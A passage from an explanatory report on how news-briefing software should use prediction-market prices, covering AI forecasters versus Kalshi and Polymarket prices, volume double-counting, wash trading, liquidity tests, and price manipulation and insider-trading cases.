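| Model with search, not shown the price | 0.085 |
| Model with search, shown the price | 0.075 |

The earlier model would have done better by copying the market price in its prompt. The newer model improved on the price when it could search, but without search it scored 0.103, worse than the price's 0.096.

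That improvement is uncertain because two of the 76 questions could account for all of it. The difference between 0.096 and 0.075 adds up to about 1.6 over the 76 questions, and if one forecaster gives a probability of 90% and the other 10%, a single outcome makes a difference of 0.8. The prices were also fairly easy to beat. ForecastBench takes some of its market questions from Manifold and Metaculus, where nobody bets real money. Superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments, also beat those prices, with a score of 0.074.

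The result reversed on a harder set that is closer to what a briefing covers. Alur and colleagues took 322 markets on politics, economics and technology, each with at least 5,000 contracts traded, and made forecasts at five dates for each. Market prices scored 0.111 and the AIA Forecaster scored 0.126, where lower is better. A combination of the two still beat market prices alone, so the AIA Forecaster's forecasts contained information that the prices lacked.

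### Asking a model to revise the price

In *Forecasting Future Language*, Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2026) tested how prompt wording affects GPT-5.1's forecasts. They used 856 Kalshi "mentions" contracts on whether a company would say a particular word in its next earnings call, with prices from a week before the call. In what they call market-conditioned prompting, they told the model to start from the price and revise it only in light of the evidence.

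| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Model with the question only | 0.264 |
| Model with news and the previous call's transcript | 0.199 |
| The same, with the price included as plain text | 0.167 |
| The same, with instructions to start from the price | 0.147 |
| Market price alone | 0.140 |
| 70% market price, 30% instructed model | 0.139 |

The simplest briefing software gives the model the price without instructions. If it also asks the model how likely the event is, these results suggest that the answer will be a clearly worse forecast than the price. Instructions recovered most of the loss but not all of it.

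The mixture scored only 0.001 better than the price, and its calibration was slightly worse. In one place, the paper's text gives the market's score as 0.144, a discrepancy several times larger than the improvement. The contracts came from just 70 calls, so many of the outcomes may be related. One of the researchers works for Kalshi.

The model seemed most helpful when the market price was closer to 50 cents. In 70 cases, the price and the instructed model were on opposite sides of 50%. The model was closer to the outcome in 22 of the 38 cases where the price was between 50 and 70 cents, which could easily be luck, and in only one of the 14 where the price was above 70 cents.

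Trading data on their own seem to add even less. Jia and colleagues trained nine models on the trading histories of Polymarket contracts, and none beat the last price's Brier score of 0.162. The best model scored 0.173. The test covered only 18 contracts, and the margin of error for the price's score ran from 0.099 to 0.231, so the results can't rank the methods reliably. In a larger test in the same paper, they trained a model to adjust Polymarket's prices on basketball games using recent price moves, volume and other trading data. It didn't make the probabilities more accurate, and a betting strategy based on it lost money in 2026.

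### The newest models

AI forecasters have improved a great deal since the AIA report. On Metaculus, a team of the ten best bots trailed a team of professional forecasters by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a summer gap of 0.26 points, which is far too small to distinguish from zero. The choice of bots still matters, since a team of all 274 trailed the professionals by about 12 points.

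The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* comes to a similar conclusion, though the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and the comparison relies on a statistical extrapolation from them. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the finding, but the company sells human forecasts, and its statement that Metaculus's professionals lead "by a large margin" no longer matches the results. Its stronger argument is that an AI that bases its forecasts on market prices "will move when the market moves", and so will repeat the market's overreactions. Such a forecast is not independent of the market price, so a briefing has no reason to be more confident when the two agree.

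Neither comparison shows whether AI forecasts are better than prices, because both use people as the standard. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (Gu, Kagan and colleagues, 2026) compared forecasts from 18 models, each covering at least 600 events, with Kalshi and Polymarket prices from the same moments. Among the leading models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol beat the price by between 0.003 and 0.008 on the Brier score, with margins of error that excluded zero. Two versions of GPT-5.5 that differed only in their prompts did slightly worse than the price, and so did several other models.

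This is the best evidence so far that a model can beat the market, but the lead is small. With 18 models in the comparison, part of the top few models' lead is probably luck. This paper, too, has a Kalshi employee among its researchers. A small lead would also be easier to achieve for a model that started from the market prices than for one that forecast from scratch.

Trading profits are a poor measure of how accurate a forecaster's probabilities are. Gu and colleagues give the example of an event with a true chance of 60%, a market price of 50 cents and a forecaster who says 90%. The forecast is off by 30 percentage points and the price by only 10. Yet a forecaster who buys at 50 cents earns an average of 10 cents per share, because the true chance is also above the price. An AI that makes money by trading may still produce probabilities that are too inaccurate to publish.

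### When to adjust a price

Most briefing software makes one request to one model, often without a search, unlike the systems that came close to matching the market. Li and colleagues tested that arrangement on 3,000 Polymarket questions, giving six models only the question. On recent questions, the four Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192, better than the score of about 0.216 from always forecasting the base rate. A model relying only on its training therefore has some forecasting skill, but probably much less than a market with active trading.

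Software like this should copy the price into the briefing unchanged, ideally by inserting the number after the model has written the text. Developers shouldn't prompt the model for a probability. The model can still explain what has happened since yesterday, which doesn't require it to forecast better than the market.

Adjusting the market price with an AI forecast is reasonable if the AI system can search current news and has beaten prices taken at the same time on similar questions newer than its training data. Even then, most of the weight should stay on the price. The mixture from Kim and colleagues puts 70% of the weight on the price and 30% on the model, so a price of 62 cents and a model estimate of 72% give 65%. That three-point change would rarely matter to a reader, so the adjustment may not be worth the added complexity for an actively traded contract.

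The same formula is unsuitable for larger disagreements. If the price is 62 cents and the model's forecast is 20%, the formula gives 49%, an estimate with no support from either source. The model may have misread the contract, or the price may date from before an important announcement. A briefing program can check the contract's rules and the time of the last trade, and leave the contract out if it can't find the reason for the gap.

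The case for using an AI model's estimate is strongest when the market has no reliable current price, because buyers' and sellers' offers are far apart or nobody has traded since the news broke. Tests against actively traded contracts provide little evidence of how well a model forecasts in these conditions. A briefing that uses the model's estimate should label it as an AI forecast and give the last market price and its date beside it, since a reader who sees "markets give 40%" will assume that someone was willing to trade at 40 cents.

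## What trading volume measures and whether it picks out reliable prices

Trading volume is only a count of trades, but briefing software that sorts contracts by volume assumes that the most traded contracts have the most trustworthy prices. The data feeds also contain several figures that are easy to confuse.

### Volume, open positions and liquidity

Suppose a contract on whether a minister will resign by December opens on Monday. Ana buys 100 "yes" shares at 30 cents each, and Ben buys the 100 matching "no" shares at 70 cents each. On Tuesday morning Ana sells her shares to Carla for 40 cents each, and then nobody trades until Wednesday evening.

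| Figure | Value on Wednesday evening | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime volume | 200 shares | All trading since the contract opened |
| 24-hour volume | 0 | Trading in the past day |
| Open positions ("open interest") | 100 "yes" and 100 "no" shares | What people still hold |
| Liquidity | Depends on the offers now waiting | How much anyone can trade without moving the price much |

Liquidity can be good even when 24-hour volume is zero. If buyers are offering 39 cents each for 2,000 shares and sellers are asking 41 cents each for 2,000, the price is current even though nobody has traded for a day.

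Volume can rise while traders are leaving the market. If Carla and Ben both want to sell on Thursday, Polymarket can match them, cancel their 100 pairs of shares and divide the $1 behind each pair between them. Lifetime volume rises to 300 shares and open positions fall to zero.

The two kinds of volume also favour different contracts. Lifetime volume includes trades from months ago, so a contract can stay near the top of a ranking after traders have lost interest in it. Ranking by 24-hour volume favours contracts that are about to close, when a forecast is least useful to readers. Crane and Strumpf (2026), in *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets*, analysed trading records that Kalshi gave them for its 2024 election contracts. Buyers spent $338 million on those contracts in just over a month, including $114 million on election day.

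### Shares or dollars

Someone who buys 10,000 shares at 2 cents pays $200 and collects $10,000 if they win. Either number can appear as the trade's volume. Slivkoff (2025), in *Polymarket Volume Is Being Double-Counted*, calls the first "cash flow volume" and the second, which counts each share as $1, "notional volume". If the exchange created the shares for this trade, a third figure could be the $9,800 that someone else paid for the matching "no" shares.

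The choice can reverse a ranking, as in these two imaginary contracts.

| Contract | Shares traded | Average price | Money spent on them |
|---|---|---|---|
| An outsider wins a party's nomination | 5,000,000 | 2 cents | $100,000 |
| The central bank cuts interest rates next month | 1,000,000 | 60 cents | $600,000 |

The outsider's contract has five times the interest-rate contract's volume in shares but only a sixth of its volume in dollars. Ranking contracts by shares traded therefore moves unlikely outcomes up the list, and their prices tend to be too high relative to their true chances.

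The difference is much smaller in totals for a whole exchange. By mid-October 2025, people had traded 29.0 billion shares on Polymarket for $15.5 billion, or about 53 cents a share, according to *Network-Based Detection of Wash Trading* (Sirolly, Ma and colleagues, 2026).

A website can report volume in dollars under either method. Protos' *Polymarket volume misreported as data providers double-count trades, report* quotes a data analyst affiliated with Polymarket, who said its site shows "notional taker volume", as Kalshi does. Under that method, the $200 purchase counts as $10,000. A developer can find out which method a feed uses by adding up the trades in one 2-cent contract, because the two methods give totals that differ by a factor of 50.

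### Trades that count twice

Many published figures for Polymarket's trading volume have been twice as large as they should be. For each trade, Polymarket's blockchain record gets an entry for each person whose waiting offer was filled and another for the person who accepted those offers. Slivkoff found that most dashboards added up all the entries and so counted every trade twice.

One of his examples also shows how much the possible totals can differ. A trader sold 10,000 "yes" shares at 0.9 cents each and received $90. One buyer took about 3,157 of them for $28.41. The exchange matched the other 6,843 with someone who was selling "no" shares, cancelled the pairs and paid that person $6,781.39. Adding up every entry gives 20,000 shares and $6,899.80, compared with 10,000 shares and $90 in the first seller's entry alone.

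Slivkoff works for Paradigm, an investment firm that has a stake in Kalshi and so had a commercial reason to want Polymarket's figures to look smaller. But the finding seems sound, because Dune also describes two entries per match in its guide to Polymarket data and tells users to filter one out. Slivkoff reports that the data companies DefiLlama, Allium and Blockworks were correcting their dashboards, and the analyst quoted by Protos said that Polymarket's own website never had the problem.

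Doubling every contract's volume doesn't change the order of a list that covers only Polymarket. If the software combines exchanges, though, a Polymarket contract with $6 million in trading would appear above a Kalshi contract with $10 million. According to Slivkoff, a total of around $2.5 billion for October 2024 in historical data is a sign of double counting.

### What a volume ranking selects

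In *What Prediction-Market Contracts Reveal at Launch*, Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026) examined 802,863 settled Polymarket contracts from January 2023 to May 2026. Half of them had a lifetime trading volume of less than about $3,500. The top 1% accounted for 62.4% of all volume, an average of roughly $5.3 million per contract. Any list of the ten most traded contracts therefore comes from a very small and unusual part of the exchange.

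Mahrous and Di Pietro studied what makes a contract popular by trying to predict its volume from information available before trading began. Basic facts such as the contract's planned length explained 22% of the variation in volume, measured on a logarithmic scale. Adding the topic explained another 29%. The wording of the question and the drafting of the rules together added less than 3%. Their best model, which also allowed these features to interact, explained about 75%.

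So most of the difference in volume between contracts was predictable before they had a price. Volume mainly reflects what people like to bet on, so it can be only a weak indicator of how well traders later priced the contracts.

Roughly 90% of the trading on Kalshi is in sports contracts, according to Asterisk, and over 80% of the trading on Polymarket is in sports, cryptocurrency prices or elections. Le's data, which count shares and end in December 2025, put sports lower, at 76% of Kalshi's volume. On Polymarket, politics had about 31% of the shares traded, sports 26% and cryptocurrency 13%. An unfiltered list of Kalshi's most traded contracts will usually be mostly sports.

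Volume is also lopsided within serious subjects, so removing sports and cryptocurrency doesn't solve the problem. Asterisk found $238 million in trading on whether Judy Shelton would be nominated to chair the Federal Reserve. The 196 tariff contracts, which Asterisk considered the most valuable group on government policy, had $144 million combined, so a ranking by volume would put the Shelton contract above every one of them. Among contracts that help people interpret economic news, 85% of the volume was in contracts on American interest rates, which futures markets and economists already forecast.

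A volume cutoff that works one year may also fail the next. Mahrous and Di Pietro trained a model on contracts up to late 2025 and used it to predict which later ones would reach $1,000 in volume. Given one contract that did and one that didn't, the model picked the right one only 58% of the time, compared with 94% when the training and test contracts came from the same period. In 2026 Polymarket added large numbers of short, repetitive contracts. Those on which way a cryptocurrency would move in 15 minutes alone accounted for 343,098 contracts in the sample.

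Contracts unlike anything Polymarket had listed before had nearly four times the volume of others on the same topic from the same period. A contract's sudden appearance near the top of a list ranked by volume can therefore alert an editor to a new story, even if it isn't evidence that the price is right.

### Disputed contracts

Traders can formally challenge a proposed settlement, usually because they disagree about whether the event met the contract's rules. Polymarket's records show whether traders challenged the settlement for 529,408 of the contracts that Mahrous and Di Pietro studied. They challenged 1,634, or 0.31%, but those contracts had 8.6% of the volume.

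About one in 320 contracts was disputed, but those contracts accounted for about one in 12 dollars traded. A program that chose contracts at random in proportion to their trading volume would therefore pick a disputed one 28 times as often as a program that gave every contract an equal chance. If it chose ten contracts by volume, at least one would be disputed about 59% of the time, compared with 3% if every contract had an equal chance.

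The figure for a list of the ten most traded contracts could be higher or lower, since the study doesn't give a dispute rate for the top of the ranking. The factor of 28 is also based on lifetime volume, which includes any trading during the dispute. Some of these contracts may have become heavily traded because people were betting on how the dispute would end, in which case a briefing published months earlier would not have ranked them so high. But there is also reason to expect more disputes in popular contracts, because more people have money at stake on a doubtful result.

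Disputes matter to a briefing because they often mean that a market's title doesn't match its rules. The price may then be a good forecast of how the market will settle but a poor forecast of the event in the headline. A briefing that ranks markets by volume is more likely to report such a price.

### Wash trading

Some trades exist only to increase volume. In wash trading, one person or a group working together trades the same shares back and forth without taking real risk. US law prohibits this, but it was easy on Polymarket for years because anyone could open many accounts anonymously and the exchange charged no trading fees. Traders also had a motive, because they expected Polymarket to issue its own cryptocurrency and give some of it to active users, a plan the company confirmed in October 2025.

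Sirolly and colleagues, most of whom work at Columbia University, built a method to detect wash trading. They first scored each account by how often it closed its positions. A high score isn't suspicious in itself, since professional traders who post offers on both sides also close positions often. The researchers then repeatedly adjusted each account's score towards the scores of the accounts it traded with. Professional traders' scores fall because they trade with ordinary people who hold their shares. Accounts that trade mostly with other high-scoring accounts keep high scores, and the researchers classified trades between them as likely wash trades.

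By this method, nearly 25% of Polymarket's total volume up to October 2025 looked like wash trading. The share reached almost 60% in December 2024, fell below 5% by May 2025 and was back at about 20% in early October. It was 45% in sports, 17% in elections and 3% in cryptocurrency. In one week of March 2025 the estimate for election contracts was 95%, so a ranking of those contracts by weekly volume would have reflected almost entirely apparent wash trading.

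Dubach found far less in 600 contracts from February and March 2026. The share of suspicious trades was 0.97% in the median contract and 22.2% in the worst. But he counted only trades in which an account traded with itself or two accounts reversed their trade within about four minutes. Polymarket has blocked accounts from trading with themselves since April 2023, so the first test could find very little. Traders could avoid the second test by passing shares among three accounts instead of two. Dubach therefore calls his result a lower bound.

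The two studies are therefore compatible. They also cover different periods, and Polymarket began charging fees in January 2026, which makes wash trading more expensive. More than half of Dubach's contracts were on cryptocurrency, where Sirolly and colleagues had found the least wash trading. The 25% may also include some honest trades, because nobody knows which trades were fake. It is unclear how much of Polymarket's volume is wash trading today, but in the past there has been enough to determine which contracts topped the list.

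Fees don't protect all contracts equally against inflated volume. Under the formula that Dune gives for newer Polymarket contracts, the fee is proportional to price × (1 − price), so the fee on a 1-cent share is about 4% of the fee on a 50-cent share. If a website ranks contracts by shares traded, contracts on very unlikely events are the cheapest to push up the list. Polymarket's home page ranks contracts by 24-hour volume by default, so the extra trades can also attract real traders, whose trades raise the volume further.

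### Why more trading might help

None of this would matter much if heavily traded contracts still had more reliable prices, and there is a good theoretical argument that they should. Suppose research that takes $500 worth of someone's time would show that a 50-cent contract has a 60% chance of paying out. If they can buy only 200 shares near that price, they expect to make $20, so they won't do the research. If they can buy 20,000, they expect to make $2,000, so they do the research and their buying corrects the price.

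In this argument, people who trade for fun or out of loyalty help because the researcher can profit from them. Economists have shown that if everyone were rational and started with the same beliefs, nobody would trade, since any offer would suggest that the other side knew something. Large volume therefore requires people who disagree or who trade for reasons other than profit. Readers can't tell from volume alone whether well-informed traders have enough money to outweigh the rest.

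Crane and Strumpf found that on Kalshi in 2024, people who made only one trade put 73% of their money on Kamala Harris, as one would expect from where Kalshi's customers lived. But people with more than 100 trades accounted for 93% of the volume, and the side they took was unrelated to the politics of their home areas. This fits the idea that a minority of active, profit-seeking traders sets the price.

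The argument is about liquidity, though. The researcher in the example needs 20,000 shares to be on offer now, however many changed hands last month. In Dubach's data, volume and liquidity appear only loosely connected. Among contracts of the same age, subject and price level, those with ten times the volume had about 2.6 times as many shares waiting in the order book.

### Bigger exchanges in the 2024 election

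*Prediction Markets?* (Clinton and Huang, 2025) provides the best-known evidence against using volume to identify reliable prices. It covers more than 2,500 political contracts in the last five weeks of the 2024 campaign. On PredictIt, a small exchange that limited each trader to $850 per contract, 93% of contracts "correctly predicted outcomes better than chance", compared with 78% on Kalshi and 67% on Polymarket, the largest of the three. A later version of the paper specifies that the prices came from the eve of the election.

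"Better than chance" appears to mean that the price was on the correct side of 50 cents. Jack Such, who runs media relations for Kalshi, told DL News (*Are Polymarket and Kalshi as reliable as they say?*) that the researchers should have measured calibration instead, and that by this standard Kalshi was "almost perfectly accurate". His objection is fair, and it applies equally to the accuracy figures on Polymarket's website. His claim about Kalshi is less convincing, at least for politics, where Le found the exchange's calibration was worst. Clinton replied that the paper "was not really about accuracy at all" and that its main point was how differently the exchanges priced the same events.

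A more serious problem is that the exchanges listed contracts on different types of events. Kalshi, and especially Polymarket, offered many contracts on details such as the exact winning margin or whether a candidate would say a particular word, and these were the least accurate. According to Good Authority's *The perils of election prediction markets* (2025), the difference in accuracy between Kalshi and Polymarket disappeared once Clinton and Huang accounted for the type of event, although PredictIt remained more accurate than both. Among contracts on the same type of event, those with more trading were no more accurate than others.

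Polymarket's 67% is also strangely low. In Le's data, about 69% of Polymarket's political contracts settled as "No", so always answering "No" would have done slightly better. Prices on the night before an election should predict better than that. The two samples contain different contracts, which may partly explain the low figure, but it is a weak basis for ranking the exchanges.

Crane and Strumpf compared the exchanges on the same races and ranked them in the opposite order. The table shows their Brier scores for the presidential race over the last month of the campaign, along with the average chance each source gave Trump. The last column shows the approximate score the same forecasts would have received if Harris had won.

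| Source | Average chance for Trump | Brier score (lower is better) | Score if Harris had won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polymarket | 59.5% | 0.166 | 0.36 |
| Kalshi | 57.1% | 0.185 | 0.33 |
| PredictIt | 53% | 0.219 | 0.28 |
| Three forecasting models based on polls | 50–51% | 0.241–0.252 | 0.25–0.26 |

The ranking only reflects how high a probability each source gave the eventual winner, and one different result would have reversed it, so it is weak evidence of whether large exchanges forecast better. In races with more varied results, the scores are nearly equal. Polymarket and Kalshi tied at 0.090 across 19 Senate contests. On the two Senate races that PredictIt also listed, PredictIt scored 0.119 and Kalshi 0.117.

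The least-traded contracts did perform badly. Six days before the election, Kalshi opened contracts on 24 House seats, and buyers spent only $236,000 on all of them. Their prices scored 0.241, hardly better than answering 50% every time, while the polling site FiveThirtyEight scored 0.192. Crane and Strumpf think a lack of money explains this but accept that the sample is too small to rule out chance. Polymarket did about as badly on the 16 House races that both markets covered.

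Larger exchanges seem to react first. Aktuğ and Torul (2026) tracked nine betting platforms during the same campaign and estimated that almost 85% of new information reached prices through Polymarket and Betfair, a British exchange. That speed is useful when a story is developing, but a price that moves first can still move too far. Good Authority reports that the national presidential contracts, the most heavily traded, often rose one day and fell back the next. DL News reports this pattern in 58% of Polymarket's national presidential contracts. A briefing that explains every overnight move in a popular contract will therefore often explain one that is about to reverse.

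### Volume and accuracy beyond one election

Asterisk compared volume with accuracy across both exchanges from January 2024 to March 2026. Among contracts that lasted at least 90 days, about a quarter of the sample, those with more trading were more accurate. Among shorter contracts, volume and accuracy had no statistically significant relationship. Asterisk suggests that popular short contracts may attract poorly informed traders, and that experts take time to arrive. Another possibility is that a few people placing very large bets produce much of the volume, in which case the price doesn't reflect the views of a crowd.

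Even the result for long contracts may partly reflect easy questions, since some of the most traded ones are on outcomes that almost everyone considers impossible.

Le found that prices in Kalshi's political contracts were less accurate in larger trades. This does not fit easily with economists' usual expectation that large trades come from informed traders and so should have more accurate prices.

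| Size of trade | Calibration slope, Kalshi politics | 70 cents corresponds to |
|---|---|---|
| 1 share | 1.19 | 73% |
| 2–10 shares | 1.22 | 74% |
| 11–100 shares | 1.37 | 76% |
| More than 100 shares | 1.74 | 81% |

As before, a slope above 1 means prices were too close to 50%, and the last column leaves out the intercept. In sports the slope was about 1.0 for every size of trade.

"Large" is a relative term here. A hundred shares at 50 cents cost $50, and trades above that size made up 94% of Kalshi's political volume. The table therefore mainly compares ordinary trades with very small ones. It also compares trades rather than contracts, and the same contract can have both large and small trades. Le checked whether large trades took place earlier, when prices are less accurate, and found that they tended to happen later.

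The difference between large and single-share trades remained when Le accounted for trades on the same event being related, but its size is very uncertain. The average gap in slope was 0.53, with plausible values from 0.12 to 1.80. On Polymarket the gap was smaller and could easily have been zero. Large trades are therefore not reliably worse, but these data show no sign that they make political prices better.

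People traded 11 times as many political shares on Polymarket as on Kalshi, yet Polymarket's average calibration slope for political markets, 1.45, was not much better than Kalshi's 1.61. At those slopes, a 70-cent price corresponds to a 77% chance on Polymarket and an 80% chance on Kalshi. If the extra trading improved calibration at all, it removed only a small part of the error.

In *Liquidity and Prediction Market Efficiency* (2008), the economist Paul Tetlock reached a similar conclusion about sports and financial contracts on an exchange called TradeSports. He found that greater liquidity did not bring prices closer to outcomes and sometimes went with larger errors, so the most liquid contract may not be the most accurate.

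A severe lack of liquidity, however, does seem to make prices less reliable. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (2024) compared markets that use an order book, as Kalshi and Polymarket do, with markets that use a formula to set prices. In an order book, a trade needs another person's offer, whereas the formula always quotes a price, so anyone can trade at any time. The formula was more accurate, especially on questions with little activity. A likely reason is that someone who spots a wrong price in an empty order book has nobody to trade with.

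The evidence fits a threshold better than a steady rise in accuracy with volume. Prices are less accurate when almost nobody is willing to trade, but above that level, additional volume is only weakly and inconsistently linked to accuracy. Hypermind, which has an interest in the result, reports that its play-money prices were as accurate as those on Polymarket and Kalshi.

### Relevance first, then liquidity

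A briefing program should therefore choose its subjects before it checks trading figures. An editor can supply a list, or the program can take the main stories from the day's news and search for contracts on them. The program should then keep one or two contracts from each event group, so that a single election doesn't fill the page.

Liquidity comes in only after that, as a test that each contract passes or fails. Andy Hall, a political scientist whom Good Authority cites, also recommends that news outlets consider liquidity. The imaginary contracts below show how the results can differ from a ranking by volume.

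| Contract | 24-hour volume | Best offers to buy and sell | Shares on offer within 5 cents of the midpoint | What the briefing does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winner of tonight's basketball game | $9,000,000 | 61 and 62 cents | 400,000 | Leaves it out as irrelevant |
| Ceasefire by 31 December | $310,000 | 48 and 62 cents | None | Prints "between 48% and 62%" or leaves it out |
| Ceasefire by 30 June | $40,000 | 33 and 35 cents | 12,000 | Prints 34% |

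Only the contract with the least volume has a price the briefing can use as it stands. The December contract may have had a burst of trading after an announcement, and most people may then have withdrawn their offers.

A reasonable starting point is to require a gap of no more than 5 cents between the best buy and sell offers, with a few hundred dollars on each side. These thresholds are a judgement, and a developer should adjust them after seeing which contracts they remove. Cheap contracts need a stricter limit, because a buy offer at 1 cent and a sell offer at 5 cents pass the test even though one price is five times the other.

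The software shouldn't sort by liquidity either. Dubach found that order books are deepest when a price is near 0 or 100 cents. By his estimate, a contract at 2 cents has about 13 times the depth of a 50-cent contract with the same volume, age and subject. Sorting by depth would therefore fill the briefing with questions that traders consider almost settled. A single reading of depth can also mislead, because anyone can post a large offer and cancel it a minute later. Several readings over an hour or so are safer.

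Trading figures are still useful for choosing between exchanges. If Kalshi and Polymarket list the same question under the same rules, the exchange with the smaller gap between buying and selling prices and more shares on offer is the better source. During the last month of the 2024 campaign, their prices for Trump differed by 2.4 points on average, so the choice would have mattered little to most readers.

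## Prices moved by manipulation and by inside information

A contract can pass a liquidity test even if one person moved its price an hour ago. That person may be a manipulator, who trades to change what other people believe, or an insider, who trades on information the public doesn't have. Manipulation makes the price a worse forecast, while insider trading usually makes it a better one because insiders buy the side they expect to win.

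Suppose a contract on a minister resigning rises from 35 to 45 cents overnight, and no news explains it. The buyer could be an aide who has seen the resignation letter or a rival who wants a headline about the minister's troubles. Price and volume look the same in both cases, so a reader can't tell from them who bought.

George Santos, a former US congressman, combined inside knowledge with manipulation. He traded a contract on whether he would attend the State of the Union address on 24 February 2026, according to Akin Gump's *CFTC Targets George Santos for Manipulative Trading* (2026). He bought "yes" shares, asked on X which suit to wear to the speech, and sold at a profit when the price rose. The next day he posted a video insisting he would attend, and about 40 minutes later began buying "no". He then posted that he was watching the speech from an airport, and sold those shares at a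 profit too.

On 31 July, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) settled the case, its first for manipulation in a prediction market. Santos gave up about $17,500 in profits, paid a penalty of the same size and accepted a three-year trading ban. Akin Gump suggests that the CFTC charged Santos with manipulation because a person can't misappropriate information about their own plans.

Wash trading inflates volume, and tampering with a resolution source can change which side gets paid. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) examines such tampering in short cryptocurrency contracts.

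### Why manipulation might correct itself

If a manipulator pushes the price of an event with a 35% chance to 45 cents, anyone who knows the true chance can buy "no" and expect to make 10 cents a share, in effect paid by the manipulator. These purchases push the price back down.

The historical evidence mostly supports this argument. *Manipulating Political Stock Markets* (Rhode and Strumpf, 2006) examines large trades meant to move election prices on Wall Street between 1880 and 1944, on the Iowa Electronic Markets and on TradeSports. These trades moved prices at first, but prices soon returned to near their earlier levels. The Iowa trades were 15 bets that the researchers placed themselves on two related markets during the 2000 presidential campaign.

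Fifteen bets are too few to detect a small effect that lasts for weeks. For the older episodes, nobody knows where prices would have gone without the manipulation. The argument also assumes that other traders can recognize a wrong price. But a trader who sees an unexplained rise from 35 to 45 cents may conclude that the buyer knows something and decide not to bet against the rise.

### An experiment on 817 markets

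Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, avoided the first two problems by moving prices at random. Between December 2023 and April 2024, they selected 817 markets on Manifold, the play-money site, each with at least ten traders. On average, they bought "yes" in a third of the markets until the price rose by 5 points, bought "no" in another third until it fell by 5 points, and left the rest alone. Each price move cost at most 200 units of Manifold's currency, then worth $2 as a donation to charity.

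The markets were randomly assigned to have their prices pushed up or down, so any lasting gap between the two groups must come from the bets or from luck.

| Time after the bets | Average gap between "yes" and "no" groups |
|---|---|
| Immediately | 10 points |
| 1 week | 7.5 points |
| 30 days | 6.9 points |
| 60 days | 5.6 points |

Other traders undid about a quarter of the shock in the first week and more slowly after that. At 60 days, the gap was still too large for luck to be a likely explanation.

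Rasooly and Rozzi explain this with a model in which traders learn from the price. A trader who sees the price rise from 40% to 45% may raise their own estimate a little, which gives them less reason to bet against the move. If everyone trusted the price completely, nobody would push it back. The results fit this model. Prices recovered 47% of the shock in a week where Metaculus had the same question, which gave traders another forecast to consult, compared with 23% elsewhere, though the difference is only weakly significant.

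Much of the persistence came from markets with little trading. Manifold sets prices by formula, so a price stays where the last trade left it until somebody trades again. In markets with some trading in the 24 hours before the bet, about half the shock was gone within a week, compared with about a fifth in the others.

A smaller follow-up used a currency that people could exchange for dollars. Across 110 markets, the researchers moved prices up or down by 4 points, at an average cost of $15.72 and a maximum of $175. Prices recovered somewhat faster, but those in the "yes" group were still higher on each of the six days with full data.

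These were small markets, and nobody has run the same experiment on a major Polymarket or Kalshi contract. Rasooly and Rozzi expect that a shock of the same size might last longer there, because it would cost more to undo and look more convincing. But prices in their experiment recovered faster in markets with more traders, which is some reason to doubt this. The question matters less for an hourly briefing, because even in the experiment most of the correction took far longer than an hour.

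### What ten points cost for an hour

Suppose Dana wants an hourly briefing to report a 45% chance that a minister will resign. The best offers on the contract are to buy at 34 cents and to sell at 36, so the midpoint is 35. Sellers have posted these imaginary offers:

| Price of "yes" | Shares on offer | Cost of buying them all |
|---|---|---|
| 36 cents | 200 | $72 |
| 38 cents | 300 | $114 |
| 40 cents | 400 | $160 |
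| 42 cents | 300 | $126 |
| 44 cents | 300 | $132 |
| **Total** | **1,500** | **$604** |

Dana buys all 1,500 shares offered below 46 cents, then bids 44 cents for 500 more, which puts the midpoint at 45. To keep it there, she has to renew her bid whenever someone accepts it. If people sell her 500 shares during the hour, she ends up with 2,000 shares that cost $824.

She can expect to recover most of that money. If the true chance is 35%, her shares are worth $700 on average, so holding them until settlement costs her an expected $124 before fees. If she instead sells them right after the hour for an average of 32 cents, she loses $184. With ten times as many shares on offer at each price, the costs would be ten times as high.

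The shape of this order book is fairly realistic, since Dubach found that traders on Polymarket spread their offers across many price levels instead of bunching them at the best price. But Dana's purchase would be unusual, because Le found that the median political trade is about 45 shares and that only 16% of large political trades on Kalshi use up offers at more than one price. Someone reading the trade records might notice her purchase, but briefing software that fetches only the current price would not detect it.

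The displayed price can be far cheaper to move when a contract has a wide gap between the best bid and the best ask, because Polymarket then shows the last trade price. If the bid is 30 cents, the ask is 45 cents and the last trade was at 35 cents, a trader can move the displayed probability from 35% to 45% by buying ten shares for $4.50. It stays at 45% until somebody else trades. The midpoint between the bid and the ask stays at 37.5 cents as long as the seller has more shares on offer at 45 cents.

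Requiring a gap of at most 5 cents stops the $4.50 version but not the $824 one. In that version the gap is 2 cents, and Dana's own offer makes the contract look liquid. A better defence is to compare the current price with its median over the past 24 hours, since one hour at 45 cents hardly changes a median of 35 cents. The median also reacts slowly to real news, so the briefing could print both numbers, as in "45%, up from about 35% for most of yesterday".

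### The trades before Maduro's capture

American forces captured Nicolás Maduro, then Venezuela's president, early on 3 January 2026. Prosecutors allege that Gannon Ken Van Dyke, a special forces soldier who helped plan the raid, used classified information to bet on it beforehand. He opened a Polymarket account around 26 December, staked about $33,000 and made about $409,881, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. Soldier Charged With Using Classified Information*. ABC News' *Jury selection starts in trial of soldier who placed Polymarket bets* (2026) dates his 13 trades to between 27 December and 2 January.

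The main contract was on Maduro losing power by 31 January. The table combines prices from ThePrint and from Newser's *Prediction Traders Rapidly Wagered on Maduro's Ouster*. All times appear to be US Eastern.

| Time | Price of "yes" |
|---|---|
| 17 December, after Trump ordered a blockade of oil tankers | briefly 24.5 cents |
| 2 January, afternoon | 6.5 cents |
| 2 January, shortly before midnight | 11 cents |
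| 3 January, 1:45 a.m. | about 50 cents |
| 3 January, shortly after 2 a.m. | about 67 cents |
| 3 January, 4:10 a.m. | 36.5 cents |
| 3 January, about 4:20 a.m., around Trump's announcement | 95.5 cents |

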